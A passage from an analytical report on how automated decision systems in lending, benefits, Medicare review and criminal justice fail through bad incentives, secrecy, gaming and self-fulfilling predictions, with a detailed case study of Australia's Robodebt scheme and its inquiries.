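The state also alleged that Earnest had trained models on human underwriters' arbitrary decisions. This is another problem with the target, because a model trained this way learns whom the underwriters favored instead of who repays. The state also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. That rule didn't depend on a prediction, so a more accurate model would not have helped the people it excluded.

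The lender's best defence of using the college default rate is that it may reflect something about graduates' job prospects that their current salaries don't. Leaving it out might then mean more defaults and higher interest rates for everyone. American law on unintended discrimination has generally allowed a practice with unequal effects if it serves a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet in a less discriminatory way. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the college rate met that standard.

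The lender refused a nurse who would have repaid partly because it did not know how each applicant would manage a loan. If it had known, it would not have needed the college rate. But it chose to fill the gap in its knowledge with her classmates' record, and this determined which borrowers would bear the consequences of its uncertainty. It could have used a different fact, asked her for more evidence or accepted slightly more risk.

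The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair outcomes. The company agreed to do this testing and to strengthen its oversight of the models. A lender that doesn't test has no figures showing a disparity that it would have to explain to a regulator or a court.

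## Incentives that reward harmful decisions

Not testing for unfairness costs a lender nothing until somebody complains, so it has a reason to leave the problem alone. Many other faults in automated decision systems benefit someone, which can keep a harmful system running after its mistakes are well known.

### Savings that an agency counts too early

Suppose a benefit agency buys software to find overpaid claimants. The agency stops 10,000 awards, each worth £1,500 over the rest of the year, and immediately reports a saving of £15 million. Software and staff cost £4 million, so the scheme seems to have saved £11 million. But 6,000 of the claimants were entitled to their money. Over the next two years, 4,000 of them appeal and win, and the other 2,000 give up.

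| | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | +£15m | £15m |
| Software and staff | −£4m | £11m |
| Refunds to the 4,000 who appeal | −£6m | £5m |
| Handling those appeals, at £500 each | −£2m | £3m |
| Money still owed to the 2,000 who give up | −£3m | £0 |
| Debts, missed rent and lost time for all 6,000, at £500 each | −£3m | −£3m |

The agency's own accounts end at the fourth row, with a surplus of £3 million. The agency keeps the money that 2,000 people never claim back, and it doesn't pay for anyone's missed rent. By the time the refunds are due, the manager who reported the £15 million may have moved to another job.

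The agency also gains financially if appealing is difficult. If another 2,000 people gave up appealing, it would save £3 million in refunds and £1 million in handling costs. Its surplus would rise to £7 million, though its decisions would be no more accurate.

A savings target adds to the problem when it exceeds actual overpayments. In this example, only £6 million of the stopped payments were overpayments. A manager who has to save £15 million can't reach that target by stopping only overpayments, but can reach it by lowering the threshold for a flag.

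Michigan received the penalties from MiDAS's fraud findings, so false accusations also brought in money. HMRC had no such reward for its child benefit checks, but it paid so little compensation that parents whose payments were wrongly suspended probably bore most of the cost of its mistakes.

*Medicare Program Integrity*, by the American health research organisation KFF, reports that checks on Medicare saved an estimated $41.9 billion in the 2025 financial year, or more than $22 for every dollar spent. Medicare is the public health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The meaning of such a figure depends on what the agency counts as a saving. KFF points out that some improper payments result from administrative errors, such as insufficient documentation. An agency that refuses to pay for a necessary operation because a form is missing saves money without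 preventing any waste.

### Medicare's fees for refusing treatment

A contractor can have a more direct incentive if its fee depends on the number of refusals. Medicare has paid contractors this way since January 2026 under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. WISeR covers decisions about whether Medicare pays for a treatment, not who is eligible for welfare, but benefits agencies could use the same payment arrangement.

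WISeR covers 13 kinds of treatment, including spinal injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. It applies in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and in each state a private company reviews requests with the help of artificial intelligence. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, Medicare pays its ordinary contractors what their reviews cost, but pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they prevent.

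CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*, from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the formula. For a refusal that qualifies,

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*.

*B* is a regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid for that treatment in the area. The discount *d* is the share of claims for the treatment that contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It keeps companies from earning money for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier *q* is 1 if a company's score for accuracy and timeliness is good, 0.95 if it is middling and 0.9 if it is poor.

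KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) gives $17,200 as the average 2024 price of a nerve stimulator. If that price is the benchmark and *d* is 10 per cent, a company earns nothing for an approval. For a refusal, it earns $3,870 if it has good scores and $3,483 if it has the worst scores.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company gets one payment per patient for a given treatment, however many times it refuses, and pays for every review. It gets no payment if a resubmission or appeal overturns the refusal, and CMS can take back money already paid. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company.

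These safeguards weaken the incentive but may not remove it. Suppose a company wrongly refuses the stimulator, and handling the refusal costs $200 more than approving it would have. If *a* is the chance that somebody overturns the refusal in time, the company's expected gain is

(1 − *a*) × $3,870 − $200.

This is positive unless *a* is above about 95 per cent. The calculation leaves out the risk of losing the contract, which probably worries a company more than a 10 per cent cut in its fee.

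Two details of the guide could also reward harmful decisions. CMS treats a resubmission more than 120 days after a refusal as a new request, so a company seems able to keep its fee for a refusal it reverses on day 130. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90 per cent approved can become exempt from review. Companies earn nothing from exempt doctors, and their decisions determine who reaches 90 per cent. There is no evidence that any company has exploited either detail.

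### The case for WISeR and its first results

Doctors have the opposite incentive. Traditional Medicare pays them for each service, so unnecessary treatment can be profitable. The Federal Register's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the official notice of the programme, cites an estimate that 25 per cent of American health spending is wasteful. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that a government inspector had warned that spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700 per cent in two years. Abe Sutton, the official in charge of WISeR, said its aim was to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care".

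Skin substitutes are a weaker argument for WISeR than their share of spending suggests. KFF found that they accounted for 83 per cent of spending on WISeR treatments in 2024, but that spending on them grew mostly because of higher prices, which advance approval does not lower. CMS separately cut those prices nationwide in January 2026 and expected spending on skin substitutes to fall by nearly 90 per cent. Most patients who need approval under WISeR want treatment for pain.

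The critics' best evidence comes from about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request waited 83 days for an answer, though CMS says companies should respond within 72 hours. A doctor wrote that three patients in deep pain had cried because they had heard nothing about their procedures.

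CMS had noticed problems too, and sent warning letters to four of the six companies, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026). CMS told New Jersey's contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. The companies whose replies are public mostly blamed a rushed start.

A high refusal rate could mean that the companies want the fee, that doctors haven't learned what paperwork to send, or that many of the requests were for wasteful treatment. The first explanation doesn't fit the behaviour of Innovaccer, Ohio's contractor. Before the launch, it told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready, although it earns nothing for approvals.

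HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the change in treatment use in the six states with the change elsewhere. In the first six months, spinal injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other WISeR treatments by 19.5 per cent, relative to their earlier levels. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the use of treatments not yet subject to approval did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

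Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so supporters and critics can both cite the figures in their favor. Under the payment formula, the company earns the same fee when a patient gives up on an injection, whether or not the patient needed it.

The companies also dispute how much their software contributes to refusals. Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care", only to automate approvals. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, contrasts this with an estimate that 62 per cent of Texas requests were approved at the first try. Both could be true. If the software approves the easy requests and clinicians refuse some of the rest, it affects which requests are open to refusal without refusing any itself.

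### Vendors who keep their methods secret

A company that sells a risk score knows much more about the score's weaknesses than the court or agency buying it, which makes it tempting to exaggerate. Raji and colleagues include "falsified or overstated capabilities" in their list of failures. For example, a vendor might test a fraud detector on 500 obvious frauds and 500 simple, honest claims, then advertise it as 95 per cent accurate. Even if the detector achieved that accuracy in the test, an agency could learn little from the figure about how it would handle difficult cases.

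Secrecy makes such claims harder to check. The best-known sentencing dispute over secrecy is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sent him to prison mentioned that COMPAS had rated him high risk. Loomis wanted to know how the tool had weighed the facts about him, but Northpointe treated the method as a trade secret.

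The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It also required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the tool's limits, including the fact that its method is secret.

Checking the inputs would have revealed another person's conviction on Loomis's file, but not a calculation fault like the one that lowered Tom's credit score. The warning doesn't help much with such faults, because a judge who knows the method is secret still can't find a mistake in it.

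Northpointe had an ordinary commercial reason to keep the COMPAS formula secret, since a rival could copy it if it were published. But in Dressel and Farid's study, a formula with two variables predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, so the secrecy may protect the company's sales more than any special accuracy.

Buyers of automated decision systems may not mind errors. The Contrarian's opinion article on benefit systems argues that a machine's decision looks neutral, so a wrong number is easier to defend than a caseworker's judgement. It is also harder to blame officials for a refusal they can't explain.

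### Lenders and customers who don't shop around

A lender can profit at a borrower's expense even if its risk model is perfect. Ben and Carla each want to borrow £6,000 for a year. They have the same risk of default, and the lender would break even on either loan at 8 per cent interest. A second model predicts how likely each is to accept an offer.

At 9 per cent, the lender makes £60 on each loan. If Ben and Carla each have a 90 per cent chance of accepting, its expected profit is £54 per offer. At 14 per cent, it makes £360 on each loan. Ben compares lenders and has only a 10 per cent chance of accepting, so the expected profit from offering him this rate is £36. Carla usually takes the first offer she gets and has a 70 per cent chance of accepting, so the expected profit from offering it to her is £252. The lender therefore charges Ben 9 per cent and Carla 14 per cent, and she pays £300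 more than he does although their risk is the same. Better information about Carla would only help the lender find the highest price she would accept.

This is hard to measure in real loans because higher prices usually reflect higher risk as well. Robert Bartlett and three co-authors avoided this problem in a 2022 study of American mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee many mortgages and charge lenders for the risk based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same category on both measures therefore pose the same default risk to the lender.

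Black and Hispanic borrowers still paid higher interest rates than comparable borrowers. The researchers estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year across these mortgages and others insured by the federal government. On the guaranteed mortgages, online lenders that relied on algorithms had similar gaps to other lenders. One explanation is that lenders charge more where borrowers compare fewer offers, but the study didn't observe how many offers borrowers compared.

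The size of the penalty is also in dispute. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo studied government-insured mortgages using data on both interest rates and upfront charges. Minority borrowers paid higher rates but less upfront, and the two differences cancelled out.

The evidence is clearer in British home and motor insurance, where the Financial Conduct Authority found that firms raised prices for customers who were unlikely to switch. It estimated that six million policyholders would have saved a total of £1.2 billion in 2018 if they had paid the average price for their actual risk. A lender that can accurately predict which customers shop around has the same opportunity, although this evidence comes from insurance.

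### How people respond to being scored

Borrowers and claimants have incentives too. In what computer scientists call strategic classification, people change the facts that a system sees in order to get a better decision. If a change costs *k*, a favourable decision is worth *v*, and the change raises the chance of that decision from *p*₀ to *p*₁, it is worth making when

*k* < *v*(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

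Amira owes £2,000 on a credit card with a limit of £2,500, so she is using 80 per cent of her limit. She wants a loan that would be worth £900 to her. The lender approves 20 per cent of people like her, but 70 per cent of similar people who use only 25 per cent of their limits. Getting down to 25 per cent would therefore raise her chance of approval by 50 percentage points, which is worth £450 to her.

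She could work extra shifts and pay off £1,375, leaving a debt of £625. Or she could phone the card company and ask for a limit of £8,000, which would also bring her balance down to 25 per cent of her limit while she still owed £2,000. Paying off the debt is honest improvement because it makes her more able to repay a new loan, whereas raising the limit is gaming. The lender sees the same percentage either way, and the phone call takes her ten minutes.

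If enough people make the phone call, the percentage becomes a poor guide to risk. The lender might respond by approving only people who use less than 10 per cent of their limits. This catches some of the gamers, but it also rejects a careful borrower at 25 per cent who doesn't know the trick. Penn and Patty's review of earlier research describes a general problem in which gaming is harder for some groups than others, so a rule designed to resist it can impose unequal burdens. The review also distinguishes gaming, which changes the data the system receives but not the base rate of default, from honest improvement, which lowers that rate.

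This gives agencies and lenders a better reason for secrecy than protecting a product. DWP withholds the details its advances model uses, and publishing them would probably help some fraudsters. But secrecy also keeps honest people from learning what to improve. The case for publishing is stronger where the easiest way to raise a score is to do what the lender wants, such as paying bills on time.

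People may also respond to rules they only half understand. A Devpolicy contributor studied cash transfers in Indonesia that didn't shrink as people earned more, although later rounds used employment status, among other facts, to rank households. In the year after the later programmes began, employment fell by about 2 per cent and formal employment by about 8 per cent, but the effect was short-lived. Recipients became less likely to take formal jobs, though few seem to have left one. They may have feared that a job the government could see would make them lose future help, but this explanation is inferred from the pattern of employment.

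When an Indonesian worker turns down a formal job to stay eligible for benefits, his circumstances really have changed, so he isn't gaming in Amira's sense. He may earn less than he could have, and a model that classed his household as poor would then be right.

### Predictions that come true because someone acts on them

A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. Researchers use the broader term "performative prediction" when acting on a prediction changes what happens next.

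Suppose a court's risk tool assigns each of 100 defendants a 30 per cent chance of reoffending, when their real risk is 20 per cent. The court detains them before trial. Some lose their jobs or homes, and 30 of the 100 reoffend after their release. Anyone who checked the tool against these results would conclude it was perfectly calibrated. If its developer retrained it on the same records, it would learn to give similar people a high score again.

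Interest rates can have the same effect. On a £6,000 loan repaid monthly over three years, the payment is about £194 at 10 per cent interest and £255 at 30 per cent. A borrower who can spare £220 a month can afford the payments on the first loan but not the second. If a lender charges her 30 per cent because it judges her risky, she will probably default, and the default will seem to confirm its judgement.

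The strongest field evidence comes from American bail hearings, where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. Some judges are stricter than others, so similar defendants are treated differently by chance, and researchers can compare their outcomes. Arpit Gupta and two co-authors made this comparison in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, and estimated in 2016 that setting money bail raised the likelihood of conviction by 12 per cent and reoffending by 6 to 9 per cent.

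In a larger study published in 2018, Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang also found that detention before trial made defendants more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. Detention also made them less likely to have a formal job later. Unlike the smaller study, this one found no net effect on future crime, because the offences prevented while people were locked up roughly offset an increase afterwards.

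Both studies measured judges' decisions, not the effect of a risk score, but they show that the mechanism is real, at least for convictions. If a defendant pleads guilty to get out of jail, the conviction will raise his score the next time he is arrested, whether or not he committed the crime.

A false prediction that comes true because people acted on it is convenient for everyone who relied on it. The vendor can report that its tool is accurate, and the judge can point to the defendant's later arrest. To discover the mistake, they would need evidence about similar people whom the court treated differently, and neither has much reason to collect it.

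### When a bad incentive becomes corruption

Under the working test, all these cases can involve corrupted incentives, but most don't involve corruption in the legal sense. A company that collects a WISeR fee is doing what its public contract pays it to do. A lender that charges Carla 14 per cent may not be breaking any law, depending on where she lives and how the lender set her rate.

Bribery requires more than a bad incentive. Under American federal law, prosecutors must show that an official corruptly sought or accepted something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. If a WISeR company secretly paid an official to ignore its refusal rate, that could be a bribe. Two Pennsylvania judges went to prison after taking secret payments connected to private detention centres where one of them had sent children. People could see that the payments were corrupt without examining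 the quality of every sentence.

Some definitions of corruption include abuse of office even when no one is paid. This is why an Australian anti-corruption commission could investigate officials over Robodebt, a scheme that raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients.

Fraud usually depends on what a person knew. KFF defines Medicare fraud as knowingly submitting false information or misrepresenting facts to get a payment, so a wrong claim alone doesn't prove it. The same applies to software vendors. Suppose a vendor tells an agency in January that its fraud detector is 95 per cent accurate, and believes it. In March, the vendor's own tests show that most of the flags are wrong. If it repeats the claim in April to get the next payment, it is making the same false statement as in January, but now knowingly.

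An investigator needs dated evidence of what people knew, such as test results, internal warnings and records of who changed a threshold and why. A high error rate may be a good reason to look for these documents, but it can't replace them. An emailed instruction for reviewers to refuse a fixed share of requests, regardless of patients' records, would be much stronger evidence of intent than a 50 per cent refusal rate.

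The False Claims Act, the main American civil law against defrauding the federal government, counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. A vendor that cancelled tests in March because it expected bad results could therefore still be liable for a claim it made in April. But if the testers, the sales staff and the agency's managers each knew only some of the facts, it may be impossible to show that any one of them knew enough.

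## Robodebt as a test of the classification

Australian investigators faced this problem with Robodebt, an automated scheme used to pursue hundreds of thousands of people for benefit debts between 2015 and 2019. Many of the debts were false, and the government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any debt based only on the scheme's method. A Royal Commission, an anti-corruption investigation and a class action have since revealed much about who knew what and when, so the case is a good test of how well the five kinds of failure fit a real scandal.

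### How averaging invented debts

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, while the tax office held separate records of their pay. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement, describes how Robodebt compared the two. The scheme spread the income in the tax records evenly over a period and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported, the scheme flagged a possible overpayment.

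Leah, an imaginary warehouse worker, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000. Then her job ends, and she claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting that she has no income. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, her supposed debt is

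13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = 13 × A$425 = A$5,525.

Leah owes nothing. The software correctly calculated that her income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The mistake is to infer that she earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she was claiming.

Suppose that Grace earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid it while claiming benefits for 13 of them. Her annual income is the same as Leah's, so the software cannot use it to distinguish the two women and demands the same A$5,525 from Grace, who does owe it.

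Averaging was also unlawful as the only basis for a debt, because the law required the department to consider what a person actually earned each fortnight. Even Grace's debt would have been unlawful if the department had no other evidence, although the amount happened to be right.

### Making recipients disprove the debt

Compliance officers had previously investigated such discrepancies by hand. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that they usually tried to contact the recipient and sought information from third parties. If a thorough search failed, they sometimes used averaging. Robodebt removed the officer's search and relied on recipients to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't provide enough evidence, it used the average.

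This reversed the burden of proof, so Leah had to show that she hadn't been working while she claimed. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips from a job they had left years earlier. As in Michigan, someone who had moved house and never saw the letter could end up with a debt.

According to Beach, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by reducing their later benefits, taking their tax refunds and collecting money from their bank accounts.

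### A savings plan that depended on averaging

Scott Morrison, later prime minister, became minister for social services in December 2014. The Royal Commission, as quoted by Beach, found that he had made clear to senior officials that he wanted budget savings and a crackdown on people cheating the system. He described himself as a "welfare cop". Officials at Human Services had already started developing the averaging plan, which became part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through averaging. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, puts the scheme's savings goal at A$4.77 billion, including lower staff costs.

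The National Anti-Corruption Commission points out that the projected savings were possible only with automatic averaging. Officials couldn't remove this unlawful part of the plan and still promise the same savings.

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and had warned about averaging from the start. The table shows what happened to that warning.

| Date | Event |
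|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advise that averaging may not comply with the law. Its policy staff warn that the debts may be wrong. |
| February 2015 | A brief tells Morrison that the plan would need new legislation. He authorises officials to develop it further. |
| Late February 2015 | A Human Services manager tells Social Services officials that the revised plan will not involve averaging. |
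| March 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves the plan. The proposal does not mention averaging and says that no new legislation is needed. |
| January 2017 | After public criticism, Human Services pauses the scheme to make changes. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, begins an inquiry. |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, whom Social Services has misled, concludes that the scheme complies with the law. It resumes. |
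| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advises that aspects of averaging do not comply with the law. |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts based only on averaging. |

Officials had many other warnings. A tribunal that heard benefit appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt, but Human Services kept using it. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically changed it. It also found that Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

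In 2017 Human Services hired the consultants PwC to help fix the scheme, but PwC never delivered its final report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had probably told the firm not to deliver it. The department had already given the minister equally damaging information in confidence, but feared the report would leak or become public through a freedom of information request.

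At a Senate hearing in March 2018, a senator told a department official that the scheme had been a disaster. The official replied, "I'm looking at savings," Gizmodo Australia reported.

### What the Royal Commission and anti-corruption investigation found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in a government statement by Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three known suicides.

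In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that an official inspector found this decision flawed because the head of the NACC had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, then led an investigation into whether the six had acted corruptly in particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. She did not re-examine the whole scheme. The official who probably stopped the PwC report, for example, was not one of the six.

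The NACC published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that averaging would be central to it. The NACC concluded that he had deliberately misled them. It was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that no new legislation was necessary.
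- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman in 2017. She left the 2014 legal advice out of one response. In another, she wrongly suggested that the advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed its plans for averaging.

Both findings rested on dishonesty in carrying out official duties. The NACC used the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. It did not refer either official for prosecution because a criminal court could not use what they had told the NACC and because the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

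The NACC found that Morrison and three senior officials, Kathryn Campbell, Annette Musolino and Catherine Halbert, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments ran the scheme, but stressed that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption.

### The disagreement over Morrison

The Royal Commission and the NACC differed most over what Morrison should have noticed in 2015. In February he read that the plan needed new legislation, but the March proposal stated that it didn't. The Royal Commission thought he was obliged to ask why. It found that he knew the plan still involved averaging, and that by failing to ask, he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

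The NACC accepted Morrison's evidence that he had not thought the two documents were inconsistent. The February brief was only a request for permission to develop an idea, while the March proposal was the departments' final advice. Departments often changed their views between those stages. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, and ministers on the committee relied mainly on summaries from the finance department.

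The two inquiries also disagreed about what would have happened if Morrison had asked. The Royal Commission thought Wilson would have told him that Human Services had dropped averaging, which Morrison would have known was wrong. The NACC thought Wilson would have passed the question to an official who now considered averaging lawful. In that case, Morrison would have heard that Social Services had come to understand the plan better, and could reasonably have accepted the answer.

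The NACC's reasoning that the minister was not dishonest is persuasive, since a busy minister could easily trust the final advice. It is less convincing as a defence of how he did his job, because the February brief had identified the one legal problem that could stop the plan, and he could have quickly asked whether officials had solved it.

Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the outcome and expressed sympathy for the people harmed. He blamed officials for inaccurate advice and said that events would have been very different if Social Services had not withheld its advice about legislation. This criticism is fair for the March proposal, but he had been told about the advice in the February brief.

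Critics objected to the NACC's work on several grounds. Monash Lens argued that ministers can escape responsibility by saying that nobody advised them, and that the two officials may suffer little beyond damaged reputations. Independent Australia criticised the decision to hold every hearing in private and thought the investigators had believed self-serving accounts too readily. In Crikey's *Cut Through podcast transcript 20 March 2026* (2026), the journalist Rick Morton disputed officials' claim that they had thought averaging was a last resort. He said their own pilots had shown that people weren't responding and that the scheme was averaging incomes on a massive scale.

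Morton's objection is consistent with the NACC's finding that compliance officers had once used averaging as a last resort. But if officials could see from the pilots that averaging had become routine, the earlier practice was a poor excuse for continuing to use it.

### Compensation and its current status

A class action against the government began in November 2019. A court approved the first settlement, of about A$112 million, in June 2021. The judge, Bernard Murphy, thought at the time that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

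The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used them to seek an appeal against the first settlement. They argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, so no court has ruled on that claim. Beach, who approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, thought such claims were generally hard to prove but that this one was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known.

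The government will pay up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and A$60 million to administer the payments, in addition to the first settlement. Claimants can generally choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment:

- People who repaid an averaged debt that they did not owe, or owed only in part, can get A$1,750 without proving further loss.
- People who repaid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had repaid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them.
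- An individual assessment can lead to much more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness.

Close relatives and partners of people whose deaths were linked to a debt can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result, but only through an individual assessment. People who answered the letters and received debts based on their own information get nothing.

About 125,000 people are due to receive compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Under the administrator's current timetable, given in Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments from mid-2028. Some claimants will therefore have waited more than a decade. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported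 that the company that funded the appeal went to court in August 2026 over the A$35 million the judge had awarded it.

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including roughly A$1 billion in debts that the government demanded but never collected. The two settlements are a better measure of the cost. They come to as much as A$660 million, on top of refunds of the money the government had wrongly taken.

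### Which kinds of failure it contained

The scheme's official purpose was to identify and recover overpayments. If the department had known exactly what each person earned each fortnight, Leah would not have received a bill. The false debts were therefore capability failures under the working test.

It is harder to say whether they came from ignorance or error. The tax records didn't show when Leah had earned her money, which looks like ignorance. But she had reported her fortnightly income correctly, and her employer could have confirmed when she left. The department replaced her correct figures with an average. This was an error in the software's instructions, not in how the software carried them out.

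Some cases would have been impossible to check, perhaps because an employer had closed and the payslips were lost. The department's ignorance would then have been genuine, but its response was still an error, because a lack of evidence about a person's income doesn't prove a debt.

The NACC blamed Withnell's conduct partly on his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. That ignorance counts as error in this classification too, because the legal rule existed and Social Services had pointed it out. There is little sign of impaired reliability, since the software would have sent Leah the same wrong bill every time it was given the same figures.

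The department also gave too little weight to false debts, which is a value failure. Suppose phoning an employer costs A$100 in staff time, and half of the people who don't answer the letters owe nothing. Checking everyone who didn't answer would cost A$200 for each false debt prevented. By not checking, the department would be treating a false bill for A$5,525 as less serious than a A$200 expense.

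Incentives explain much of why the errors lasted. The department could have stopped the false debts by checking people's actual income again, but it would have lost most of the promised savings. After 2017, admitting the problem would also have embarrassed people who had approved or defended the scheme. The NACC cleared four of the six, but incentives may still have influenced their decisions.

The classification depends heavily on which aim we assign to the scheme. If the aim was to save A$1.7 billion, the false debts were a value failure, because they counted towards that total and perfect information about people's incomes would have made the scheme worse at meeting it. The official purpose seems the better choice of aim, since even the scheme's defenders claimed that it was finding real overpayments. But the savings target explains why so few of them checked that claim.

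### Was it a technological failure?

The sociologist Paul Henman has argued that Robodebt was not a technological failure. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an Australian research centre on machine reasoning, similarly said in a statement published by Medianet (2023) that the scheme used no artificial intelligence and was "a human failure at mathematics". In his view, automation magnified what were still human decisions.

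*A failure of artificial intelligence* (Graycar and Masters, 2021) goes further and blames a bureaucratic process meant to harm and stigmatise people on benefits. The later investigations support part of this, since they found dishonesty and disregard for people's rights. But a wish to harm recipients is harder to establish, and the NACC accepted that some staff who designed the scheme honestly believed it was lawful.

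Other researchers give technology a larger role. In *Robodebt*, Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024) treat the scheme as a failure of an information system in which people and technology worked together. InnovationAus reports that the Royal Commission called the scheme's automated decision-making "a massive systemic failure", and argues that a policy cannot be separated from the technology that carries it out.

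Henman is right if "technological failure" means that the software malfunctioned. People chose averaging, ignored the legal advice and misled those who asked about it, and better programming would not have stopped them. But the technology still mattered. Compliance officers had used averaging one case at a time, after looking for better evidence. Software made it possible to use it against hundreds of thousands of people without that search.

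## How failures are measured and traced to a cause

Investigators need several methods because each one misses some causes. Robodebt's software averaged people's incomes correctly, so testing its arithmetic would have revealed no errors. Checking a few dozen debts against employers' pay records would have exposed the false ones, but not the officials who concealed legal advice.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
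|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Poor prediction of the recorded outcome | A bad target, or software that differs from the tested model |
| Calibration check | Scores that are too high or too low on average | People with the same score but different risks |
| Error rates by group | Mistakes that fall more heavily on one group | Groups that nobody recorded |
| Case-file audit | Wrong facts and misapplied rules | Rare mistakes, and facts missing from the file |
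| Appeal reversals | Mistakes that a tribunal recognises | Mistakes that nobody appeals |
| Complaints | New problems, often early | Mistakes that people don't notice or that benefit them |
| Incident database | Kinds of failure seen elsewhere | How often they happen |
| Randomised trial | Whether the system changes decisions and outcomes | Why it does, and whether it would do so elsewhere |

### Tests on past data

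In a held-out test, developers keep some past cases out of the training data and then check how well the model predicts them. The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge held out half of the families in their data. The test exposes a model that has only memorised its training data, but the held-out cases usually come from the same records as the training data and share the same faults.

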